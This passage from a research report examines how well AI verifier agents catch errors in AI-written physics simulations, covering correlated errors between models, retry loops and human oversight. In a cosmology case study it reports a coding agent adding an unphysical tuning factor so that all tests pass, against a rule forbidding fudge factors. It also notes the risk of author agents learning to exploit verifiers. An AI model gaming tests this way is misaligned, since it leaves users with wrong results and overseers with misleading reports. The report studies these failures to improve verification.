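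Such measurements would need problems with known answers and mistakes the author agent made itself, since planted or borrowed errors could have a different spread of a. Two verdicts on each wrong answer are enough to estimate the correlation, but the ceiling is much harder to find. Han's simulations compared a scenario in which 10% of errors always pass with one in which those same errors pass 97% of the time. Only the first has a reliability ceiling, at 91%. Five verdicts per case were barely enough to tell the two scenarios apart, but fifty were sufficient.

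Some evidence suggests that extra checks can be worthless. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used verdicts from eight language-model judges to compare a single verdict with a majority vote of nine. On competition mathematics problems, the vote changed the share of correct final answers by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. A third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges, so voting mostly confirmed the mistake. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared errors less often, the vote added up to 4.8 points. A majority vote is more lenient than requiring every verifier to accept, so these results do not test Han's formulas directly.

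### When a rejection leads to another attempt

In practice, a user would rarely give up after one rejected simulation. If the author starts again from scratch, more tasks end with an accepted result, but the accepted results are no more reliable. Iyengar proves this for a task on which every attempt has the same chance of success. With one verifier and b = 0.3, a single attempt produces an accepted, correct simulation 76% of the time. Two attempts raise this to 89%. Unlimited attempts raise it to 91%, and the remaining 9% of tasks end with an accepted error.

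Han's formula conflicts with Han's remark that false alarms in such a loop only add time and leave the reliability of the returned answers unchanged. New attempts contain the same mixture of correct and wrong work, and the verifiers remove correct work from each batch at the same rate, so ten verifiers would still leave 11.1% of the accepted simulations wrong.

Retrying is worse when the author's errors cluster on particular tasks. Suppose the author always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20%. If it keeps trying until the verifier accepts, every task ends with an approved simulation, and 20% of them are wrong, as if there had been no verifier. Real errors do cluster. In Iyengar's data, a small Llama model succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems, but it almost never solved 44 of them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl,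 Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that when false acceptances are penalized, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

Unlike a fresh attempt, repair starts from the rejected work, so it can preserve or damage the parts that were right. In the example with one verifier, 126 wrong simulations and 40 correct ones go back for repair. If every repair succeeded and the verifier accepted the results, only the 74 errors it had already passed would remain, or 7.4% of 1,000. If every repair ended in an error that the verifier accepted, 240 would be wrong, more than the 200 the author began with. Repair yields a lower error rate than discarding only if fewer than about 15 of the 166 repaired simulations end up wrong. It also gives the user 1,000 results instead of 834, which may justify a slightly higher error rate.

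*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a repairing agent by two rates: the chance r that it fixes wrong work and the chance d that it breaks correct work. If the agent tries to repair all work, whether right or wrong, the share of correct work moves towards r/(r + d) over repeated rounds. With r = 0.5 and d = 0.1, that is 83%. An author that was right 90% of the time would drop to 86% after one round.

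In one stress test, a small model received badly matched prompts and had to revise every answer five times, even those the verifier accepted. The share of correct answers fell from 70% to 12%. When the loop stopped as soon as most of the verifier's votes were favourable, 69% of answers were correct, so most of the drop came from revising answers that had already passed. In a favourable setting, five forced revisions raised the share of correct answers from 74% to 88%. These were small, older models solving arithmetic problems, and the rates for simulation code could be very different.

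The false acceptance rate m may also rise during the loop if the author agent learns to exploit the verifier, the risk that El Agente Forjador's developers described. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that even a verifier that is reliable on isolated queries can accumulate false acceptances this way.

### When a different kind of check is worth more

After one verifier in the example, 74 wrong and 760 correct simulations remain, an error rate of 8.9%. A second verifier of the same kind lowers the rate to 7.8%. Suppose the second check is instead a calculation with an exact answer, which catches only half of the errors, invisible or not. With the same false alarm rate, it leaves 37 wrong and 722 correct simulations, an error rate of 4.9%. It would match the second verifier even if it caught only 17% of the remaining errors.

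Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, proved the general result for methods of finding software faults. If A and B are the chances that two methods miss a given fault, the chance that both miss a random fault is

average(A) × average(B) + covariance(A, B)

The covariance is positive if the methods tend to miss the same faults and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses. It cannot be negative when the second method repeats the first, so repeating a method never does better than two independent checks would, and usually does worse.

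The verifier described earlier misses 10% of one kind of error and 90% of the other. Running it twice leaves 41% of the errors undetected. Pairing it with a check that has the opposite strengths, missing 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second, leaves 9%. If the two checks missed errors independently, 25% would remain. Each check catches half of the errors on its own, so their separate scores can't be used to tell which pair is better.

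Han also recommends changing the kind of check once the correlation is high, but the theory cannot predict how much a particular change would help, because one number, a, no longer describes all the checks. For simulations, a new kind of check could be an exact solution, a second numerical method or a person who reads the original article. A different language model may also help, depending on how often it makes the same mistakes as the author agent.

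Rovai's case shows how specific the difference has to be. Two further pieces of code had not flagged the initial count of 932 disagreements, which fell to 261 after a reading of the catalogue's documentation. But 42 of those 261 were still false, because the correction misinterpreted the codes for explosions and collisions. Rovai had written three automatic checks based on the first error, and none of them caught the second. A closer reading of the definitions revealed it, along with a file of later events that the program had never opened.

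Another alternative to adding verifiers is using a stronger one. When Rajput and colleagues did this on difficult mathematics, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 42% to about 5%. The stronger verifier rejected 46% of all answers, although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected roughly 15% of the correct answers.

A very simple check has a further advantage, because engineers can plausibly claim that it has no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered safety systems that pair a complex channel with one this simple. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain that it is then safe again to multiply probabilities, in this case the probability that the complex channel fails and the probability that the simple one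 is imperfect. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. A few lines of code that count the particles in a simulation might justify the claim of having no faults, but only for errors that change the count.

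## How often do AI authors and verifiers make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI authors and verifiers make the same mistakes on simulations. In other fields, researchers have found that language models make the same errors far more often than by chance, even when the models come from different companies. The overlap depends on what the author and the verifier have in common.

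### Six kinds of independence

Suppose an author agent misreads an article and uses the wrong trap depth in its simulation. A verifier can differ from that agent in six ways, and each guards against a different problem.

| The verifier has | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh conversation | The author's reasoning influences the check | The same model misreads the article again |
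| No sight of the source code | The verifier copies the code's logic into its tests | It works out the same wrong answer from the article |
| A different model | Both repeat one model's habits | Both make a mistake that many models make |
| A model from another developer | Both repeat habits from one company's training | Both make a mistake that many models make |
| A different numerical method | Both results contain the same algorithm's errors | Both methods use the wrong depth |
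| Expected results from another source | The verifier's own misunderstanding sets the standard | The expected results do not depend on the depth |

A system can separate the verifier from the author in some ways but not others. PhysVEC's scientific verifier reads the source code and apparently uses the same model as the author agent, but human experts supply its expected results. Hamdi and colleagues tested author-verifier pairs on finite element simulations. Their verifier started in a fresh conversation, used a model from another developer and had no access to the source code, but it had to work out the expected results itself.

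### A fresh conversation and a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews by the model that wrote the work with reviews by other models. (This is not the Song whose team built the MOOSE benchmark.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Reviewers listed the errors they found, and a program matched these with the planted ones.

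Each of the ten set-ups had 90 reviews. Some reviewers saw only the work, while others also saw the original request. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of planted errors that a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors.

| Reviewer | With the request | Work only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | 27.1% | – |
| Claude, same conversation, second round | 21.7% | – |
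| Claude, fresh conversation | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |

Claude scored 1.5 points higher when it reviewed its work in a new conversation that showed only the work than when it reviewed it in the conversation where it wrote it. Chance could explain this gap. An earlier report by Song found a significant benefit, but its significance test used only the first of three runs. Asking Claude to review again in the same conversation lowered its score, and this was the only set-up that differed significantly from the review in a new conversation.

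The overlap between reviews is a better measure of whether reviewers miss the same errors. To calculate it, Song divided the number of errors both reviews found by the number at least one found. Two fresh Claude reviews overlapped by 52% on average, and a fresh review overlapped with a same-conversation review by 60%, so a new conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude found. Claude's overlap was lower with GPT-5.4 (46%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (37%). Some of that drop may only reflect differences in how many errors each model finds.

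A second model helped most when Song combined two reviews. In the first run, where both models were given only the work, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh Claude reviews together found 42.7%, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

However, GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces of work where every review succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not significant. The first run was also favourable. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30% to 43%.

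Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed many of the same errors. There were 35 errors that both models caught and 65 that both missed. If their successes had been independent, those figures would have been about 24 and 54. Some errors are harder for any reviewer to notice, so the overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the models reason alike. Whatever the cause, a user who relied on both reviews would miss those 65 errors.

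In several comparisons, using a different model as the reviewer did not help. A single GPT-5.4 review was not significantly better than a single fresh Claude review, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the same conversation. On the Python modules, the category closest to simulation, Claude's fresh review had the highest F1 score, at 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 with the request scored 42.1% and Claude scored 24.5%. Song did not test the differences between categories for significance.

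Song attributes about 9% of the other models' 1,995 unmatched findings to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly false claims that some tool or feature did not exist. A verifier could make the same mistake about a recent version of a simulation library.

The scoring is also uncertain. The matching program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it misdescribed the error. It also compared the reviews' wording with descriptions in Korean, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted what Claude found. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the model's original output, and excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

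Other research gives some support for using a different model as the verifier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared the results when models checked their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. Checking across families was often the most useful, and self-checking brought little gain on any task. The models tended to favour solutions that resembled their own reasoning.

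### Hiding the author's work

Two more studies of general programming support hiding the source code from the verifier. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) gave models faulty programs and asked for tests. Only 3% of the tests failed on the faulty program and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, wrote more tests that treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

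*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found the same problem when a model writes tests after code. Tests written after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than that of tests written independently.

These results don't justify hiding the request as well. In Song's experiment, hiding the request raised the scores of the two Gemini models by two or three points and made no difference to GPT-5.4, but Song did not test whether these changes were significant. For a simulation, the request or article is often the only description of the physical system. Without it, a verifier could notice that a Hamiltonian is non-Hermitian, but not that a trap depth differs from the article's.

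The clearest measurement of how often a model repeats an error without seeing its earlier answer comes from medical images.

### Do models favour their own errors?

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images, such as which organ a scan shows or how many lesions are visible. Each model answered questions from five datasets and then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

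Jin and colleagues tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than those of other models. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Some verifiers might be more lenient with every model, and some models' errors might be easier to accept, so the statistical analysis accounted for both.

All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than comparable errors from other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier accepted half of the other models' errors, these ratios would mean that it accepted about 70% to 90% of its own.

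A verifier may favour its own model's wrong answers because it would make the same mistakes, which is a simpler explanation than the model recognising its own style. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it repeated the error or gave a compatible answer in 79% of cases.

The shared error can then survive repeated feedback. In a five-round loop, the answering model received the verifier's verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong but accepted by the verifier at the end. Only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

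Jin and colleagues got better results by asking the model a narrower question. When it gave two different answers, they used the disagreement to define one visible feature that would distinguish the two answers. In a fresh conversation, the same model then looked for that feature without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule converted its observation into a verdict. This check caught 24% of the false acceptances but also overturned 12% of the correct acceptances.

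The equivalent for a simulation is to calculate the two-site energy before looking at the program's output. Even a verifier that uses the same language model as the author might get that small calculation right after failing to understand the full simulation.

The odds ratios themselves shouldn't be applied to physics. Medical images seem unusually hard to check. Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical image questions than on general ones. Their models were also small and judged pictures, whereas a simulation verifier can run code and compare numbers.

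### Models from different developers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence on shared errors. They analysed the answers of more than 350 models on two public sets of multiple-choice questions and a task rating job applicants. To avoid counting agreement on correct answers, they compared each pair of models only on questions that both had answered wrongly.

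The first collection had 71 models and 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. In the second collection, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using models from different developers therefore only partly reduces the problem of shared errors, and what remains may grow as models improve.

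Kim and colleagues also used some models to judge others. A judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overestimate was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

Later studies found similar results with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. At an 8% error rate, when one model is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

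Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the actual number of judges. For three judges and ρ = 0.56, the result is 1.4. The result measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

Judges from different companies were no more independent than judges from the same one. The average correlation was 0.42 between strong models from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a strong model and a small open-weight one, but the small models also made many more mistakes. A majority vote of six strong models and five small ones was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for a majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

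Errors in the answer key could explain part of the 0.56 correlation. If the key were wrong for 4% of the pairs, three judges whose own mistakes were independent could still show a correlation of about 0.48, because all three would disagree with the key on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some at random, but only for a group of much weaker judges. Those judges made so many errors of their own that a few wrong labels made little difference.

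*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines a task closer to checking a simulation, which is grading work against written criteria, as PhysVEC's verifier does with its rubric. It compares language models with decision models, which are built specifically for such judgments. Although the two kinds of model differ in design, the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include overly literal readings of the criteria and unwritten conventions.

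*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models had all answered. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both usually gave it consistently across repeated attempts, so asking either model again would not have exposed the error. The sample was small, and the rate of shared errors was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

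*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher figure, an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. A surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once, so this is weaker evidence of how often models misread an article.

### Several programs from one specification

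N-version programming runs several separately written versions of a program and usually accepts the output that most of them agree on. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether they do, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026).

In the original experiment, 27 programmers at two universities wrote Pascal programs from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 geometric conditions on a set of radar points. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a reference program. Versions failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later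 analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of fault, particularly in the geometry.

Ron and colleagues used the same specification, the same number of tests (200) and a million random inputs. They combined five coding agents, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed all the tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent.

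Some versions matched more closely than the pooled figure suggests. At least two of the 13 Pascal versions failed together on 419 inputs, compared with an expected 2.7. Two versions that each fail on 419 of a million inputs would share less than one failure by chance, on average, but 121 of the 210 pairs of faulty versions in the experiment failed on exactly the same inputs.

Using a different agent reduced the overlap in failures only slightly. Of the pairs from the same agent, 65% failed on identical inputs, compared with 55% of the pairs from different agents. Changing the programming language did not remove the overlap either, because an agent that misunderstands the geometry can make the same mistake in Rust as in Pascal.

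Most of the shared failures came from one such misunderstanding. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is sometimes enough. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 8, the faulty versions would give the wrong answer.

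Another fault arose because the specification leaves open whether to compare an angle with π − ε or its complement with π + ε. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification's comparison function allows a relative error, so they can give different results when an angle is very close to the limit. The experiment counted these differences as failures because the programs tested used a different comparison from the reference program.

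Majority voting still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single versions. One very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounted for more than half of the single-version average, and any two better versions could outvote it. Voting did not help when two members of a group made the circle mistake, because they outvoted the third.

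### Twelve models on 224 problems

The interceptor experiment used only one specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest.

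For each pair of programs, the study compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs each fail three of ten tests, they should share 0.9 failures on average, and sharing all three is three standard deviations above that. Across all pairs, the average was 2.0 standard deviations above chance on ordinary inputs and 3.4 on inputs at the limits of what the problem allows. Some tests are harder for every program, which accounts for part of the excess.

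The choice of model mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Nogueira and colleagues measured the improvement from voting as a share of what it would be if failures were independent.

| Groups of three programs | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Same model | 27% |
| Different models | 44% |
| Same language | 37% |
| Different languages | 44% |
| Same prompt style | 41% |
| Different prompt styles | 44% |

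Overall, the share of fully correct results rose from 88% with one program to 90% with three and 91% with five. Choosing a better model helped more than adding programs. GPT-OSS alone was right 98% of the time, and the best combination of two models reached 97%. In the interceptor experiment, too, none of the 11 accepted versions from OpenAI's Codex failed on any of the million inputs.

Programs that fail in different ways can also share the same underlying mistake. Nogueira and colleagues examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem about connected cells in a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities such as the grid's size and ignoring how the cells were arranged. Counting how often programs fail together would make these errors look more varied than they are.

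One of the three prompt styles asked for an unconventional solution, but it had almost no effect on shared failures. None of these studies tested the separate approach of requiring agents to use different numerical methods, such as DMRG for one and exact diagonalisation for another.

Stronger models in this study shared fewer failures with other models, whereas Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more. The tasks may explain the difference. Weaker models repeatedly made simple programming mistakes, such as using a method that was too slow, and stronger models avoided them. On multiple-choice tests, strong models' remaining errors may be mostly on questions that are misleading or have wrong answer keys. It is unclear whether stronger models share more or fewer failures on simulation code.

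### How far this carries over to simulation

The studies so far show that separate conversations, models and developers do not guarantee independent errors. The causes they identify also exist in simulation, where two agents can misread a sentence in the same way or make the same mistake in a difficult derivation. The percentages transfer less well, because some differences would make shared errors more common in simulation and others would make them less common.

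Comparing two simulations may reveal some shared failures that multiple-choice questions hide. If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, their answers must match. Two simulations with different faults will usually return different numbers, so comparing them reveals the problem unless both contain the same fault.

A verifier also has an easier job than a second author because it can test a small case instead of writing the whole simulation again. This may let it avoid the step the author got wrong. N-version experiments, in which everyone attempts the whole task, may therefore overstate how often an author and a verifier share an error.

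Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems, which are precise and self-contained, as a best case for independent errors, because real projects have more ambiguous requirements. A physics article can leave out a convention or rely on another paper to define a parameter, which gives two agents more opportunities to make the same wrong guess.

The evidence on simulation itself is indirect. Hamdi and colleagues found that the code and its test shared an assumption in 28.5% of the self-checking failures, but a single agent wrote both. Their author-verifier pairs always combined Fable with Astra, so the study cannot show whether two copies of one model would share more errors.

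In the same study's single-response results, 15 models each made five attempts at the Specht shape functions, which probably accounted for most of the pairs' wrong approvals. Only four of the 75 attempts succeeded, two by Fable and two by Gemini 4 Argon. Nearly all the models found this task difficult, but they may not have made the same mistake, because the published scores record only whether a program was correct. Comparing the failed programs' outputs on the same inputs would show how many were wrong in the same way.

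## What must still come from people or from outside the agents?

If an author agent and a verifier share a misunderstanding, neither can correct it. Something outside both has to settle what the simulation should represent and which results count as right. In the systems described so far, this was usually a reference program, a published figure or, in PhysVEC, a rubric that human experts wrote. A detailed record from cosmology shows how far one agent got with a reference program and where it needed a physicist.

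### A cosmology code and its supervisor

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 12 work days spent supervising the coding agent Claude Code. The agent wrote CLAX-PT, a program of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. The program outputs nine power spectra, which give the strength of the clustering at each length scale. An established program, CLASS-PT, already computes these spectra, so the agent could test its functions against reference values. The work took 57 sessions. The agent started each with no memory of the others, so a shared log recorded what it had tried.

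Nguyen lists 15 events that needed attention. The agent resolved ten by itself, including a mismatch between a matrix stored by rows and a reference that stored it by columns. Nguyen sped up the resolution of two more by noticing results of the wrong magnitude, which comparing the curves' shapes did not reveal. The agent could not resolve the last three.

These totals make the agent look slightly better than it was. According to the appendix, one of the ten events was the agent introducing a correction that Nguyen later rejected, and a stricter count would give 13 or 14 events.

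### The three errors

Astronomers infer a galaxy's distance from its redshift, which also depends on how the galaxy is moving. This distorts the map along the line of sight, so the measured clustering depends on direction. Six of CLAX-PT's nine spectra describe that dependence. Sound waves in the early universe also left a ripple in the spectra, and large-scale flows of matter damp it by a factor exp(−k²Σ²), where k is the wavenumber and

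Σ²(μ) = (1 + f(2 + f)μ²)σ_v² + f²μ²(μ² − 1)σ_BAO²

Here μ is the cosine of the angle to the line of sight, f is the growth rate of cosmic structure, and the two σ² values set the overall size. Σ² is σ_v² across the line of sight (μ = 0) and (1 + f)²σ_v² along it (μ = 1), which is nearly three times as large if f = 0.7.

The agent had found two paths in CLASS-PT, a simple one that applies the same damping in every direction and a more complex one that does not, and had designed its code around the simple one. The six spectra were wrong by 8% to 86%, and for 33 sessions the agent adjusted coefficients, improving one spectrum while making another worse. When Nguyen asked in general terms whether the design could represent the physics, the agent reaffirmed the design. It rewrote the calculation only after Nguyen named direction-dependent damping. The rewrite took a single session and reduced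 the errors to between 1% and 2%.

Two spectra still failed their tests. The agent multiplied one correction term by an adjustable number α, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine spectra within 1% of the reference. Every test passed, but α corresponds to nothing in CLASS-PT or in the theory. Nguyen's written rules prohibited "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as a free parameter in an existing formula.

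The remaining problem was finding the right formula. The leading-order part of the spectrum still used uniform damping. Moving that part into the new direction-dependent calculation took three lines of code, and all nine spectra then passed without α.

Strictly speaking, the reference tests missed only α, although the paper's abstract states that they missed all three errors. The tests failed throughout the 33 sessions, so they showed that something was wrong but not that the design was the cause. They also exposed the faulty leading-order formula until α masked it. A separate verifier that reported only numerical discrepancies would have given the agent no new information.

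The heated rod from the first section shows how a tuned number hides an error. With ten intervals, the program gives 0.3684 at time 0.1 instead of the correct 0.3727. Multiplying every output by 1.0117 fixes that result, but the output at time 0.2 is still more than 1% too low, so a test at a second time would reveal the tuning.

Nguyen likewise expects α = 0.27 to fail for other cosmological parameters, though the paper gives no measured error. The project's rules required tests at several sets of parameters, but those tests missed the problem with α. Setting α to 0 exposed it, because some errors then rose above 1%, which suggested that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen also asked whether α came from CLASS-PT or from a derivation, and the agent correctly answered that it came from neither. The correction lasted 50 minutes.

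Nguyen's project had no separate verifier, so it does not establish Nguyen's conclusion that only the physicist can detect a wrong mechanism that produces right numbers. A verifier could ask where every new constant comes from, a question Nguyen recommends making compulsory. The design error is stronger evidence that human judgement is needed, because a general prompt to reconsider had failed and the agent needed a specific idea from physics.

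This case involved one coding agent, one physicist and one program. Nguyen stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the record cannot show how often a physicist's advice would have been wrong. Nguyen credits the supervision rules more than the model's ability for the trustworthy result, but there was no second model or set of rules for comparison.

### One request, several valid simulations

The agent could use CLASS-PT to determine both what to compute and whether it had succeeded. Most requests come without such a program. Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, using an agent called JutulGPT. It writes scripts for JutulDarcy, a simulator of flow through porous rock, and repairs them until a run finishes. A run finishes only if the solver converges and the errors in mass conservation are small enough, so a finished run is better evidence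 than the absence of an error message.

A finished run certifies only the equations and settings in the script, although Lie and colleagues call it a certificate of physical validity. In one example, the user wanted two simulations of water displacing oil, one favourable and one unfavourable. At one point the agent swapped the viscosities for the two cases in its notes. It had them right in its later explanation, but the simulator, JutulDarcy, would have accepted either labelling.

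A larger example was a dome-shaped reservoir with three layers of rock. Water enters through four wells at the corners and pushes oil towards three wells inside. The user told JutulGPT to ask about important decisions, and it asked several questions, including about the porosity, the viscosities and the starting conditions. JutulGPT then described the finished model in three texts of decreasing detail. Lie and colleagues gave each text to a fresh agent and asked it to rebuild the model. All three new models ran and produced plausible flow, but none was identical to the original.

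| Text given to the new agent | Main differences from the original |
|---|---|
| Exact instructions | Different rock properties in each cell |
| Technical report | Incompressible fluids; different rock properties in each cell |
| Short journal-style summary | Incompressible fluids; inner wells moved; dome shaped differently |

The exact instructions included the random seed, the number that starts a sequence of random values. But the new script drew those values in a different order, so the same seed produced different rock.

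Compressibility had a larger effect. Water and oil formed a patchy mixture in the original model, but in the one rebuilt from the technical report, the denser water sank beneath the oil and ran along the bottom layer. Both models conserve mass and solve their own equations, so no test of the code can show which one the user meant.

JutulGPT made the fluids compressible by calling a function that does so by default. Because it never explicitly decided this, the assumption was missing from both its log and the report. Lie and colleagues suggest a checklist of everything a script leaves to defaults, which the agent would log or ask the user to confirm. The short summary wrongly stated that the densities were constant, so an agent that followed it faithfully would build a different reservoir model from the original.

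Rebuilding a model from its description can reveal such gaps when the results differ, but matching results prove less. Two of the three new models had incompressible fluids, so comparing only those two would have suggested that the matter was settled. In the factory simulations described earlier, all nine attempts misread "has doubled" in the same way.

Human modellers have the same difficulty. Lie and colleagues cite a benchmark for underground carbon dioxide storage in which 18 teams worked from an unusually detailed description. The teams' unreported choices affected the results at least as much as the computational choices they documented. Replacing the agent with an expert would not remove the ambiguity. The agent has to notice it, and the person who made the request has to explain what they meant. Lie and colleagues rebuilt only one reservoir, once from each text, so their study does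 not show how often agents fail to notice ambiguity.

### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians have far more authoritative checkers in programs such as Lean, which test whether every step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) call this a "hard boundary" in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a review of verification in fundamental physics. A proof is either valid or not, so an agent can explore freely and its failures remain detectable. They find nothing comparable for physics analyses, where correctness is probabilistic, depends on the field and often becomes clear only in hindsight.

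Grosso and colleagues focus mainly on statistical analyses of experimental data, but the contrast also applies to simulations. A formal proof could establish that the rod's discretisation error shrinks in proportion to Δx², or that a function always returns a Hermitian matrix, but not that an article's authors meant 0.16 as the height of the trap at its ends, or that a real rod loses little heat through its sides.

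*Autonomous Research Agents* points out a related limitation of proof checkers, which cannot judge whether a formal statement expresses the claim the mathematician had in mind. A person still has to read the statement, but it may be only a few lines long even when the proof is enormous. A simulation's intended meaning depends on its boundary conditions, parameters, defaults and tolerances, so a person has much more to read.

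### Where the physical world supplies the check

*Autonomous Research Agents* is more optimistic about some fields. It ranks eight kinds of check by how sound they are and how hard they are for an agent to pass without being right. Formal proof comes first and executable tests second. Instruments, simulators and conservation laws share third place, and a language model's own judgement comes last. On this view, verification is already strong in parts of engineering and Earth science, where an agent must produce a number that can be checked against a simulator or instrument.

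The survey's best example is CAMEO, a materials-discovery system from 2020. CAMEO measured real samples and used the measurements to choose its next experiment, so a confident but wrong prediction would be checked against real data. The survey found nine systems that used their results in their next step, but it counted only CAMEO as externally validated, and CAMEO predates language-model agents.

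These checks are less decisive when the simulation itself is in question. A simulator cannot serve as an outside check on its own set-up, as the two reservoirs show. A second simulator helps, but Grosso and colleagues warn that nature may behave in ways neither model captures. Agreement with instrument measurements is not decisive either, because errors can cancel, and a measurement may confirm an agent's result but not the explanation for it.

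The two positions are compatible because a field can have excellent checks on particular numbers and still have nothing that certifies a whole analysis. To protect the existing checks, Grosso and colleagues recommend letting agents tune an analysis only on simulated data and using the real measurements once, at the end. The agent then cannot fit its method to chance features of the real data.

### What an auditor needs to see

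A person can review an agent's verdict only if the evidence behind it is kept. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found released code for 20 (83%). Only nine (38%) came with random seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of a run). Sixteen came with an explanation of how the reported result was selected.

Most of these systems do AI research, not physical simulation. The survey did not test whether the released code still runs. One person assigned the labels from the full papers. A second person relabelled ten systems from their abstracts and agreed on 90% of the labels for released material. The figures support the narrow point that developers share code more often than records of what that code did.

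For a simulation, the failures above suggest the following records.

| Question for the auditor | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which system did the agent simulate? | The request, any clarifications, the final parameters and all defaults |
| Can someone else repeat the run? | The code, inputs, seeds and exact software versions |
| Why should the tests be believed? | The source of each expected result and tolerance, with any later changes |
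| Does each adjusted number have a physical meaning? | The origin of each new constant, and the results at other values |
| Is this the best of many attempts? | Every attempt, and the rule for choosing among them |
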